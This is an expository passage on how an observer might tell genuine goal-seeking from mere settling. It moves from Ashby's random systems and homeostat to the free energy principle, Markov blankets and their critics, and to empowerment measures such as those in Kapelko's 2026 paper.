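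An observer could say that a system pursues a goal under almost any rule. For example, if a system has 1,000 states and we choose at random which state follows each one, on average the system can keep returning to only about 39 of them, and it leaves all the others for good. An observer who called those 39 states the system's goal would find that it reached the goal from every starting point, even though the rule was random.

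The principle does exclude some systems. If each state also has only one state that leads to it, as in an ideal pendulum without friction, the system keeps returning to every state on its cycle and never leaves any of them for good. Ashby counted such cycles as a kind of equilibrium, but such a system does not select. Selection requires different starting points to lead to the same result, as they do for both a ball in a bowl with friction and a thermostat.

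According to ashby.info (1949), an online archive of Ashby's journals, he noted that goal-seeking behaviour does not necessarily imply feedback. But his most famous machine had two layers of feedback, which made it quite unlike a ball in a bowl.

Ashby completed the homeostat in 1948. It had four units, each with a needle that moved in response to currents from the others. While the needles stayed near the middle, the machine's connections stayed the same. When a needle strayed too far, a switch moved to another of its 25 settings, and kept changing until the needles settled. The four switches together allowed 390,625 combinations. If Ashby reversed a connection by hand, so that a correction pushed a needle the wrong way, the switches would change settings until the needles settled again.

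The helmsman can do this, but the torpedo with swapped rudder cables cannot. An observer could therefore use Ashby's second layer to distinguish some goal-seeking machines from others by experiment. Ashby did not regard the homeostat as an exception to his general principle, since its needles and switches together are another system that settles down. But the resident learns much less from knowing that the homeostat settles than from knowing that it changes its own connections until it settles.

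### Things that persist and avoid surprise

The free energy principle, which the British neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the 2000s, makes a related claim about anything that persists. Its supporters define a thing by a boundary, called a Markov blanket, through which all influence between the inside and the outside passes. A cell's membrane is the standard illustration. The principle states that a thing which keeps such a boundary behaves as if it were minimising surprise:

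surprise = −ln p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of finding a thing of this kind in state s. Surprise is a measure of how improbable that state is, not a feeling. Fish are nearly always in water, so a fish on land has high surprise. A fish that stays in the water behaves as if it wanted to keep its surprise low. Free energy is easier to work with and is never lower than surprise, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) describes two ways for a system to do this. It can change its model of the world to fit what happens, or it can act to make the world fit the model. Friston calls the combination active inference.

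James Watt's governor, the pair of spinning balls that regulates a steam engine, shows how widely this description applies. The philosopher Tim van Gelder had made it a standard example of control without any internal model. In *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) still wrote a model of the steam engine that one could attribute to the governor, and derived equations for the governor's "perception" and "action" as ways of reducing the error in its predictions. They regarded the model as a description for an observer and did not conclude that the governor predicts anything. They warned that virtually any system can be described this way, so the theory may explain little about minds.

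Suppose a governed engine averages 100 revolutions per minute and typically strays from this by 5, while an engine with no governor has the same average but typically strays by 20. If the deviations follow a bell curve and we measure each engine's surprise relative to its surprise at 100, a speed of 115 is about 4.2 nats more surprising for the governed engine. But the governed engine is rarely at 115, and averaged over time, each engine's surprise is exactly half a nat above its minimum. By definition, each engine stays close to the states in which we usually find it.

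Low total surprise cannot by itself be a sign of purpose, since a stone at the bottom of a hole has an even more concentrated range of positions than the governed engine has of speeds. The governor does make a difference to the total, which is on average about 1.4 nats lower for the governed engine because its speeds are more concentrated.

### Restoring a contrast

Supporters of the principle have drawn distinctions to deal with such cases. *The Markov Blankets of Life* (Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2018) separates mere active inference from adaptive active inference. Its example of mere active inference is a pair of pendulum clocks on a shared beam. The clocks gradually fall into step, and one can describe each as inferring the other's motion. An organism's active inference is adaptive because the organism can choose between actions by considering what each would lead to.

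This excludes the clocks, but an observer still has to find out which systems consider the future. Attributing a model of the future to a system is not enough to show that it does, since Baltieri and colleagues could attribute a model to a governor. The observer would have to change what an action leads to, as in the experiments with the mouse on ice, and see whether the system then acts differently. Those experiments do not require the free energy principle, although it may help to model their results.

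Friston and colleagues (2023), in *Path Integrals, Particular Kinds, and Strange Things*, restated the principle as a principle of least action for the paths of "particles", by which they mean things with a boundary of the right kind. They distinguished active particles, which act on their surroundings, from inert ones, which do not. Some active particles are "strange", meaning that their actions do not directly affect their internal states. A strange particle can therefore be described as inferring its own actions from what it senses. The paper suggests that strange particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour.

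An inert stone is a proper contrast for a strange particle, and they differ in how their parts influence one another, which people can investigate. But a simple digital thermostat also seems to meet the condition about its own actions, since its chip switches the heater on and the result then affects the chip only through the temperature sensor. The condition may therefore be better at excluding stones than at identifying minds.

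Critics disagree about whether the principle applies to too much or too little. Mel Andrews, in *The Math Is Not the Territory* (2021), argued that it is a mathematical framework for building models and makes no empirical claim by itself. Friston had already accepted something similar in a 2018 interview, where he compared it to Hamilton's principle, the version of least action in the ball example. He said that nobody could falsify either principle, though one could ask whether a particular system conforms. This is a fair defence of using the principle in modelling, but it also means that conforming to it is no better evidence of purpose than a ball's path is.

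Aguilera and colleagues (2022), in *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?*, made nearly the opposite complaint. They studied some of the simplest systems the principle might apply to and found that its conditions held only in a narrow range of cases, which required a symmetry between perception and action that would be very unusual in living things. If they are right, the principle does exclude some systems, but these may include the organisms it was supposed to describe. Dalton Sakthivadivel replied that year with a mathematical argument that large, sparsely connected systems have a weaker, approximate kind of boundary.

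Bruineberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, objected to treating a Markov blanket as a boundary in the world. Markov blankets began as a feature of statistical models, where they show which variables a modeller can ignore when predicting another. A blanket depends on which variables the modeller has included, whereas a cell membrane exists regardless of anyone's model, so finding a blanket in a model does not show that the world contains a boundary there.

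More recent work partly answers this by looking for boundaries in data. Beck and Ramstead (2025) developed an algorithm that groups moving parts into objects according to how they influence one another. One of their tests used a burning fuse, where the algorithm can learn to separate the flame from the unburnt fuse even as the flame moves on to new material. This distinction is useful, but it gives no reason to think that the flame is trying to reach the end of the fuse.

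Kapelko's 2026 paper also requires an agent to balance curiosity, which leads it to situations it predicts badly, with empowerment, the ability to make a reliable difference to what happens next. A stone has no empowerment because it has no choice of action. A torpedo that can reliably steer left, right or straight ahead has log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6, bits of empowerment for a single step. However, empowerment measures what a system could do, not what it does, so a torpedo that steers at random has as much of it as one that follows a ship.

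Kapelko also calculates that functions close to an ideal agent's make up a tiny fraction of all possible functions. Suppose a function assigns a number from 0 to 10 to each of ten situations, and counts as close if every number is within half a point of the ideal agent's. About one function in ten billion would qualify. But the fraction would be the same for any other target in the middle of the range, including a function that described a stone, and Kapelko accepts that the result probably reflects the size of the space of functions more than anything about agents.
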